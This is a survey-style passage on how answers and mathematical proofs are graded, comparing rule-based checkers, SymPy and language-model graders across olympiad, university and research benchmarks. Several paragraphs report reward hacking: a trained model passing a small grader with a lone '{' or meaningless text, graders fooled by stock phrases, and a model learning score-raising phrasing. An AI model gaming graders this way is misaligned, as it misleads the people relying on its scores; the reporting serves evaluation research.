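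Human verdicts can also help correct a bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method for combining many model verdicts with a few reliable human ones. Lee and colleagues had found no improvement over human feedback alone when they combined the two, but they tested only a few methods.

With token-by-token scoring, a student earns the highest possible average reward by matching its teacher, so the method alone doesn't push the student to surpass it. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that small students stayed below their teacher, with the smallest furthest behind. Training mainly made students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

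A student can still surpass its teacher by learning from another source. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with ordinary chat. This raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B to teach the trained model on ordinary chat prompts. The student's instruction score recovered to 83%, and its score on company questions rose to 41%, compared with the teacher's 18%. The teacher's lack of training on the documents did no harm because it scored only answers to prompts unrelated to the company.

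Mechanical checks can also add information that the teacher lacks, as when the Python interpreter identified a very weak model's correct puzzle solutions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for extra information in the teacher itself. It uses the teacher from both before and after reinforcement learning, so that a stronger student could learn from the teacher's improvement without imitating the weaker model as a whole.

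## Why one proof can be written in many ways, and what that does to grading

The expressions 1/2, 0.5 and 50% stand for the same number, but a program that compares text treats them as three different answers. Programs that check final answers constantly face this problem and make mistakes because of it, and the problem is harder with proofs.

### Matching final answers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares three checkers on the same 4,000 answers, which the small model Qwen3-8B gave to the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

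| Where the checker looks for the answer | How it compares | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After the word "Answer:" | As text | 18.55% |
| After "Answer:" or, failing that, in a box | As text | 78.15% |
| In a box or a recognisable expression | As algebra | 96.35% |

The model was supposed to write "Answer:" before its result, as specified in the prompt, but it usually put the result in a box, as it had learned to do in training. The checker in the first row therefore missed most of the answers. The second checker found them but rejected 2√2 when the reference was √8. The last checker uses SymPy, an algebra program, which can work out that the two are equal.

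The choice of checker can determine whether a model seems to improve. After the developers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, its accuracy rose from 78% to 86% with a checker that compared answers as text, but fell from 96% to 93% with one that compared them algebraically. The trained model wrote simpler fractions, which helped text matching, but it also left out the box around its answer more often. When the algebraic checker also looked for "Answer:", the score recovered by 3.2 points, so the model's mathematical ability had probably not changed much.

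Hugging Face replaced a faulty checker and rescored 3,751 models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). On average, each model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. The new checker accepts 0.333333 for 1/3. The two are not exactly equal, so someone has to decide how much rounding is acceptable.

Most mistakes made by checkers that follow fixed rules are rejections of correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. The checkers also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and so give more complicated answers. On questions from across the sciences, one popular checker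 recognised only 47% of correct answers.

A language model can recheck the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using rules and a model together as the grader, it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. They then trained a small model specifically to check answers. It was more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool, and the model it was grading learned to pass by writing a single "{" or a long run of meaningless text. Large models can be fooled in this way too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Llama 3 70B wrongly passed single symbols and stock opening phrases 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6% of the time.

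Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, propose using a language model instead of algebraic comparison, and show cases where two popular rule-based tools fail. Keeping the rules and adding the model is safer, because an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly correct. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) does both. SymPy checks each answer first, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash vote on the ones it doesn't accept. The researchers also inspected 30% of those cases themselves.

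All these methods compare the candidate's result with a known one. That doesn't work for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and every candidate proof, right or wrong, ends with it.

### Three proofs and a near-copy

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². Here are three short proofs and a faulty copy of one of them.

| Proof | Text |
|---|---|
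| Induction | For n = 1, the sum is 1 = 1². Suppose the first k odd numbers sum to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². So the claim also holds for k + 1, and therefore for every n. |
| Telescoping | The k-th odd number is 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)². Adding these differences gives (1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (n² − (n − 1)²). Every square except n² cancels or is zero. |
| Reversal | Write S = 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), and write the same sum backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so 2S = 2n² and S = n². |
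| Near-copy of the induction | For n = 1, the sum is 1 = 1². Suppose the first k odd numbers sum to k². The next odd number is 2k − 1, and k² + 2k − 1 = (k + 1)². So the claim also holds for k + 1, and therefore for every n. |

The near-copy differs from the induction by two characters, and it is invalid. The number 2k − 1 is the last one already in the sum, not the next one, and k² + 2k − 1 is 2 less than (k + 1)². For k = 1, the near-copy adds 1 to 1 and gets 4. Testing the formula, even for a million values of n, wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the formula is true and only the argument for it is wrong.

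A grader that measured how closely each text matches the induction proof would give the near-copy an almost perfect score and the telescoping and reversal proofs low ones. Any threshold low enough to accept the two valid proofs would also accept the invalid near-copy.

Searching for the faulty expression doesn't work either. The expression 2k − 1 also appears in the telescoping proof, where it is correct. It would also be correct in an induction from k − 1 to k, since (k − 1)² + 2k − 1 = k². A grader has to keep track of what k stands for in each proof.

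A good way to test graders is to insert subtle errors into correct proofs of harder problems. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* with solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a certain number of points. This produced 48 solutions. Two experts gave the same score out of 7 in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. They agreed with each other more closely than any tested model agreed with the human grades.

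### Four kinds of variation

Valid proofs of the same theorem can differ in wording, notation, order of steps, amount of detail, and method.

If a proof has ten steps and each can be worded in five ways, wording alone gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. Changing the notation adds more, but the notation has to stay consistent. For example, replacing n with k throughout the induction above would give k two meanings.

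The writer has some choice in the order of the steps. The induction could check n = 1 at the end, and a proof that relies on four independent lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) can present them in 24 different orders. But if two lemmas depend on each other, the argument is circular in any order. A grader therefore has to work out which steps rely on which.

How much detail a proof needs depends on its readers. A textbook might explain why k² + 2k + 1 equals (k + 1)², while a research paper might state only that the theorem follows by an easy induction. Graders often expect too much detail. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, ordinary graders rejected valid proofs because of gaps that didn't exist or notation that specialists use without explanation. The paper's own grader, which checks each step separately, accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs.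 It did not accept the other three because they relied on ambiguous, unstated conventions, but it accepted one of them when given a reference solution.

Method is the hardest kind of variation to define. One mathematician might count the telescoping proof and the induction as two proofs, and another as two ways of writing the same proof. The telescoping proof never assumes the result for k in order to prove it for k + 1. But its main equation, 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)², is a rearrangement of the one in the induction from k − 1 to k, and a careful proof that all the terms cancel would also use induction.

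### Why there is no simple test

The function that checks an answer to a programming puzzle can be short because it tests only the answer itself, such as whether its digits add up to 679. A proof is correct if every step follows from the problem's assumptions, known results or earlier steps, and no short function can check this for a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose.

A simple test does exist for proofs in a formal language. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line. But Nesterov, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article with proofs in this form.

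Mathematicians leave out most of these lines in ordinary proofs and expect readers to fill them in. Before a program could apply Hilbert's test, someone would have to work out what each sentence means and supply the missing steps, which is most of the work of grading. Language models can attempt this translation, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests whether they still succeed when a proof is reworded.

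### When are two proofs the same?

Mathematicians were interested in comparing proofs long before language models existed. Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to the list of 23 he published in 1900. The problem was to find criteria of simplicity, and a way to show that a particular proof of a theorem is the simplest possible. Comparing proofs in this way raises the question of when two texts contain different proofs. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in a 2007 blog post when two proofs are essentially the same. Mathematicians can often recognise a new proof as a minor variant of an old one, but they have no general definition of "essentially the same".

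Logicians have proposed definitions of when two formal proofs are the same. Kosta Došen discussed two of them in a 2003 article. Under the first, two proofs are the same if removing the detours from both gives the same result. A detour might be to prove a statement for every number and then use it only for the number 5. Under the second, two proofs are the same if they generalise in the same way. Lutz Straßburger discusses proof nets, which represent a proof as a graph and so ignore differences in the order of independent steps.

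These definitions apply to formal proofs, so they can't be used to decide whether two proofs written in ordinary prose contain the same idea. In a mailing-list discussion, *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, Shipman (2020) suggests that it may be harder to say when two proofs are the same than when two algorithms are, because researchers have better methods for translating algorithms between formal systems. Shipman also mentions a paper with the mathematician John Conway that distinguishes seven proofs.

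A grader needs to decide whether a proof is valid, not whether it is the same as another proof. Sameness matters to a journal that wants new results or a teacher who suspects copying, but grading by it would cause mistakes in both directions. With the induction as the reference, a test of sameness would fail the reversal proof, which uses a different idea, and might pass the near-copy, which applies the same idea incorrectly. Comparing a proof with the nearest of several reference solutions reduces false fails, but a student can always find a method that isn't among them.

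### Unfamiliar methods in a proof course

A grader may still fall back on comparing a proof with the reference, even when told that this isn't necessary. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, tested a language model in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. They took the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts, and randomly selected 30 students' answers. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and the model each graded every answer.

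The grader was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Two copies graded the answer separately, and a third chose the better of the two verdicts. Each copy had the marking scheme and the instructor's solution, and the prompt stated in capital letters that a student's answer did not have to match that solution. For the quality of the solution, the graders had to choose one of six levels, from "absent or fundamentally flawed" to "fully correct". This is how often they chose the same one:

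| Who graded | All five parts | Last part only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 87% | 93% |
| Graduate assistants and the model | 67% | 33% |
| Undergraduate assistants and the model | 63% | 33% |

When the human assistants disagreed, often one of them had missed an error. The model usually found the errors but took off more points for them than the assistants did. It also took off points for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for a strategy that differed from the instructor's. Part of the disagreement may be a matter of opinion, because the marking scheme let graders decide whether an error was minor or major.

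The study covers only one question and one model from early 2025, and it doesn't count how many disagreements came from each cause. The gap between 87% and 67% is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, but the gap on the last part is too large to be chance. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that later parts are harder to grade because the grader has to decide how to treat mistakes carried over from earlier parts.

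Giving the model the instructor's solution may lead it to expect a particular method, but a preliminary test gives no reason to expect better grades without the solution. The model agreed with human graders on solution quality 40% of the time with the instructor's solution and 35% of the time without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Rewriting a solution and grading it again

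The students in that course differed in ability as well as in style, so their grades can't show how much the form of a proof matters by itself. To measure this, researchers would have to rewrite a proof without changing its validity and grade it again. Few experiments do this. Most studies of rewording change the problem and test the solver. For example, in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 Putnam competition problems, sometimes misleadingly, so that a volume might be called "surfacearea". The 18 models they tested became slightly less accurate. Their accuracy fell much more when the researchers changed the mathematical setting but kept the plan of the proof.

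Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, come closest to the missing experiment, though with equations instead of proofs. They gave three small open models step-by-step solutions to linear equations and asked whether every step was valid. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the usual solution subtracts 2x from both sides and continues to x = −6. An unusual one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is unnecessary but correct. A program with exact arithmetic determined which solutions were valid. These are the shares of valid solutions that each model rejected:

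| Grader | Usual form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

A third of the unusual solutions squared both sides or multiplied them by an expression containing x. Either step can introduce false answers. These solutions checked for that, but a strict grader might still object. Even if GPT-OSS 20B rejected all of these solutions, it must also have rejected at least 63% of the others, which used only harmless steps such as doubling both sides.

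The models became stricter and also worse at telling valid solutions from flawed ones. GPT-OSS 20B accepted 24% of the valid solutions in unusual form and 28% of those in which a mistake led to a wrong answer, so its verdicts were useless for separating the two. Asking it seven times and taking the majority verdict didn't help.

Training on unusual solutions raised the share of valid ones that GPT-OSS 20B accepted to 95%, but lowered the share of solutions it rejected for reaching the right answer through an invalid step from 72% to 57%. The same training mostly taught Qwen3-14B to approve solutions, whether or not they were correct. It accepted 86% of valid unusual solutions, up from 16%, but rejected only 29% of solutions with wrong answers, down from 68%. Larger models may do much better on such simple algebra, but this experiment didn't include any.

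These solutions differed in their steps, not just their wording. *RealMath-Eval* tested the effect of presentation. It took 72 answers by high-school students that Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard style without changing the reasoning, and had them graded again. The grade was still at least two points off for 89% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main cause of these errors. But the experiment used only answers the model had already misgraded, so it can't show how often new wording would turn a correct grade into a wrong one.

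Other evidence suggests that wording can matter a great deal when a model trains on a grader's scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model trained on scores from a grader that scores each step of a solution. Training raised the model's scores, but 43% of the gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. The model had apparently learned both better mathematics and phrases that raised its scores.

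Rewriting a proof without changing its validity is difficult, especially for a language model. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites proofs into separate blocks before grading them, and has a model compare each block with the original. The model looks for missing arguments, new arguments or repairs, changes in notation and misunderstandings, and is instructed not to judge whether the original is correct. Repairs are a particular danger because a grader may correctly pass the repaired text even though the student's proof is wrong. For example, a model tidying up the faulty induction might change 2k − 1 to 2k + 1.

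## How often models misjudge proofs

To measure how often graders misjudge proofs, researchers need proofs that experts have already marked. The first large tests used proofs from school competitions, which are fairly short and which many people know how to mark. Later tests used proofs from university courses and current research.

### School olympiads in 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had 11 models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. Four experts marked the solutions, with two experts on every problem. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Three language models then marked the same solutions, with a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of finished marking in the prompt. These are some of the average totals:

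| Solver | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

When grading, o3-mini gave its own solutions scores about 22 times as high as the experts did. Its scores were also no use for ranking the solvers, since it put QwQ first and the experts' top-ranked solver, DeepSeek-R1, ninth.

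o4-mini came closest to the experts but seemed to favour OpenAI, its own developer. On average, it gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 points more than the experts did, and the other seven only 2.8 more. Kinship may not be the reason, because Claude 3.7 also overrated OpenAI's solutions by more than the rest (16.0 points compared with 11.2). The experts found the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro unusually clear and well organised, so the graders may have been rewarding good presentation.

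Inflated scores were also more likely because most of the solutions deserved close to zero, and a grader can only misjudge a worthless solution by scoring it too high.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) has a better mix of right and wrong answers. Thirteen people, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds, marked 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. They marked each proof right or wrong, and 43% were right. About a tenth of the proofs were each marked by two people, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each person errs independently with probability p, two people agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which makes p about 5%.

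The researchers then tested 13 models as graders on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5, which came out after the corpus was built, did best and agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time. Some of the human verdicts were also wrong, so GPT-5's error rate may have been about 6%, close to a human grader's. With so few proofs, the 89.3% could be off by three or four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 70.6% and GPT-4.1 only 61.4%. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored higher than GPT-4.1, because 64% of the test proofs were wrong.

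Human graders marked most of the corpus using a list of possible flaws that o4-mini had written for each proof. These lists could have biased the graders towards the models' verdicts, but o4-mini's agreement with the graders did not change significantly after the lists were introduced.

Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the better results to newer models, more problems, clearer prompts and the simpler choice between right and wrong. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini was used in both studies, and its judgments matched people's on 83.8% of the proofs in the corpus.

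The researchers had four of the models that wrote the corpus grade their own and one another's proofs, and three of the four were least accurate on their own. o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of those by the other three models. A model may miss a mistake in its own proof for the same reason it made the mistake.

### University mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 272 harder problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten subjects. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Wherever possible, two experts marked each problem and a third settled disagreements. A valid proof earned full credit even if it used a different method from the reference solution.

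The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passed with at least 0.9. A score of 0.9 meant the author had overlooked something small, such as an easy special case. A proof with an actual error got at most 0.75, and so failed, even if the error affected nothing else.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models graded the same proofs, and the study gives detailed error rates for three of them. The table's balanced accuracies, and the false-fail rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, are calculated from the study's other figures.

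| Grader | Proofs passed | False passes (of proofs the experts failed) | False fails (of proofs the experts passed) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 61% |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was much stricter, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. DeepSeek-V3 made more false passes and more false fails than GPT-5.2 Pro. Its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because many of these errors cancelled out, so Gonzalez and colleagues' description of this as the best alignment is misleading.

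The graders had to return a score before giving any reasons. This may have hurt models such as Llama 4 Maverick that don't reason at length before answering. But in additional runs, graders that could write an analysis often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway.

### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The models' errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs on average 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower.

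Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of proof these subjects require. A combinatorics proof often has to construct something new, such as a one-to-one matching between two sets, and a grader has to check that the construction works. They suspect that model graders reward proofs that merely look rigorous. Many proofs in complex analysis follow a standard procedure, so experts let the author skip familiar steps, but model graders deduct points for skipping them.

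Part of the pattern would appear even if a grader were equally strict in every subject. The solvers often failed in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 27.3% of problems, but the best ones were nearly perfect in complex analysis. A grader that passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails 9% of sound ones in every subject would look lenient where experts pass 30% of proofs, because it would pass 54%, and harsh where experts pass 95%, because it would pass 88%. But a drop of about 0.15 in the average score is probably too large for this effect alone to explain, so DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were probably stricter than the experts in complex analysis.

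### Formatting, family and marking schemes

Proofs with more LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas, relative to their length tended to get higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (correlation 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not from GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). This is consistent with weaker graders favoring dense formulas. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. Denser proofs might also have been better, but then GPT-5.2 Pro, the more accurate grader, should have scored them higher too.

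Graders hardly favoured proofs from their own model family. After adjusting for the experts' scores and each grader's general strictness, the study estimated the advantage at 0.033 points for Gemini and slightly below zero for GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Only Gemini 3.0 Pro both wrote and graded proofs, while the other three graded proofs by other models in their families. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models favour their own family than about whether they favour their own proofs.

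Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro two marking schemes. The expert scheme allowed any standard graduate-level theorem, while the course scheme penalised advanced theorems that the author had not derived. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the expert scheme and 0.67 under the course scheme. The average differences from the experts' scores were 0.13 and 0.14 points, respectively.

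The researchers conclude that the model's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides its instructions, and that more detailed prompts will help little. But the two marking schemes had much in common. For one problem about paths in a network, both give the same induction as the sample solution, and a student who used it correctly would get full marks under either. The experts also marked only by the expert scheme, so a grader that followed the course scheme perfectly would have agreed with them less. The result doesn't show whether a marking scheme is better than none, which other studies have tested directly.

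### Three typical errors

Some proofs have all the expected parts but leave out the central argument. One problem in the benchmark concerned the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which has a point for each region of the original drawing. The solver assumed a one-to-one correspondence that needed to be verified and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. The experts penalised broken logic like this, while model graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure.

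Graders can also treat a fatal gap as a minor one. Another problem asked for a proof about arbitrary graphs, including infinite ones. A solver assumed the graph was finite so that its induction would end. Induction on the number of points proves nothing about an infinite graph, though the assumption looks like a small missing condition. The experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points for such assumptions.

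The opposite error is to reject a step that experts take as known. To evaluate certain integrals, mathematicians add a large semicircle to the path of integration and let its radius R grow. For 1/(1 + z²), the semicircle contributes at most πR/(R² − 1), which shrinks to zero. An expert would usually accept "the integral over the semicircle vanishes" without this calculation, but a stricter grader may count its absence as a gap.

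### Newer graders on olympiad proofs

Every grader in these three studies is now outdated. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of them, has had several successors, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 models. The error rates from the university benchmark therefore don't show how well a current model would grade proofs.

Results from MathArena, a platform run from ETH Zurich that tests models on mathematics, suggest that graders have improved a great deal, at least on olympiad problems. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe the following procedure:

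1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a marking scheme from several correct solutions, and people revise it. Most of the drafts needed major changes, some because they excluded small variations on valid methods.
2. The same model rewrites each candidate proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each give the proof up to 7 points and can run code to check calculations.
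4. If their scores are close, the lowest one counts. Otherwise each grader reads all three evaluations and scores the proof again, and the lowest new score counts.
5. People review every solution and set the final score.

These are the scores for the three graders' own solutions, as percentages of the maximum:

| Solver | After human review | All three graders | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
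|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

A year earlier, the average score o3-mini gave had been four times the experts' average. GPT-5.4's totals were almost identical to the human graders'. The other two models still scored weaker solutions too high, and Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated Claude's by 19 points.

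The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read the graders' explanations before they set the final scores. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the three graders had between them found every real flaw. If all three missed an error there, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. Six olympiad problems also can't show how well the same graders would do on university mathematics.

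MathArena has since retired its proof competitions, partly because they had become too easy. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. Its current tests draw on recent research papers and avoid the need to grade written proofs:

- One test asks for a final answer, which a model compares with the known one. This grader gave the correct verdict on 99.65% of earlier responses.
- Another asks the solver to try to prove a statement that is known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognise whether the solver claims to have one. It agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements turned out to be the person's mistakes.
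- A third asks for a proof in Lean, which a proof assistant checks.

The test with false statements also shows solvers admitting failure more often, which could make grading easier by leaving fewer bad proofs to catch. In the Open Proof Corpus, models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to false statements and never claimed a proof.

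Newer comparisons with human verdicts are appearing. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) includes data on how people and three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) evaluated the same submissions.

### Research problems

First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, still relies on experts to grade research-level proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten problems that contributors had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had not published. The systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three specialists reviewed each one without knowing which system had written it. About 30 specialists took part, and they did most of the work at a two-day meeting at Harvard.

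A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When a referee was unsure how serious a gap was, the organisers suggested counting the revision as minor if the referee would trust another specialist to make it without checking the result. Even with this rule, some solutions were borderline. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved "six or seven" of the ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro four or five. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the best system's own developers, counts six for that system and four for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro.

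The referees' comments help explain why a language model would find these proofs hard to grade. Solutions often covered routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones. Some attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain it. A grader that rewards structure could easily pass such a proof, and checking the citation means finding and understanding the paper. Comparing solutions with the contributors' proofs wouldn't have been enough either, because on three of the problems the systems found different arguments.

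*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* turned the referees' reports into a benchmark for testing graders, with 16 proofs and 24 errors marked by experts. The benchmark is too small to give a precise error rate, but its errors are the kinds that current systems make on unpublished problems.

The third batch, in October 2026, also relied on human referees, but its scoring accounted for the time they lose on bad proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. ProofCouncil received passing grades on nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. These results can't be compared directly with those from June because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

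Another team ran its own system on the same ten problems and had a language model grade the output. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), this grader only compared the system's stated results with the published answers and did not review the proofs.

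## Giving the grader reference solutions and marking schemes

A blind grader has to work out what a correct proof needs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to supply that information. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs, one each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for each of 145 problems. The problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three people with olympiad or similar experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. For 41% of the proofs, at least two people gave separate scores, which were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

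Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same place, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and different. The scheme also caps the score of proofs with certain gaps and lists work that earns no points, such as working through specific examples. The human graders used the schemes as a guide and gave credit for valid proofs by other methods.

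Six models then graded the proofs with different amounts of information. These are their average errors in points:

| Grader | Blind | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
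| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference solution reduced the error by only 0.1 points, while the marking scheme more than halved the error. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but not how many points an unfinished proof deserves.

Only o3 graded better with both the reference solution and the marking scheme than with the scheme alone. Adding the reference to the scheme raised every grader's scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. With the scheme alone, o3 scored proofs 0.38 points too low, so the increase probably helped by cancelling out its strictness. Most of the other graders were already too generous, and the reference made them more so.

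The scheme helped partly because the human graders had used the same one. When the researchers gave o3 the reference and a newly written scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, or to 1.20 if o3 had written the scheme itself. Both errors are still lower than the 1.33 with a reference alone, but changing the scheme removed between half and two thirds of its extra benefit.

### Why blind graders overrate weak proofs

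Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, but the error depended on the quality of the proof. Ma and colleagues compared these scores with the ones o3 gave when it had both. The unaided scores were 1.7 points higher on proofs worth 0 to 2 points and 0.8 points lower on proofs worth 5 to 7. Grading unaided therefore pushed scores towards the middle of the scale, which raised the average because most of the proofs were weak.

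To score an unfinished proof, a grader has to know how much work is left. A page of correct algebra may be most of the solution or may lead nowhere, and a grader that can't solve the problem has trouble telling which. This may explain why o3's blind scores were 1.4 points too high on problems it couldn't solve well. But hard problems also tend to get weaker proofs, so it is hard to separate the effect of not knowing the solution from the effect of the proof's quality.

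Good presentation also makes errors harder to catch for a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme. Without them, o3 gave one Putnam proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. When given both, it found that the proof relied on an inequality that fails for some values, and gave it 1 point. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two scores differed most, and 80% of them had fundamental errors despite their sophisticated presentation.

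*RefGrader* reports a similar pattern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded olympiad solutions from MathArena in a single step without a reference. The model separated complete solutions from incomplete ones quite well, but it was poor at assigning partial credit and almost never gave a score below 3. Its average error was 2.32 points. Giving every solution the average score would have produced a smaller error, 1.87 points.

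### Flexible and strict instructions

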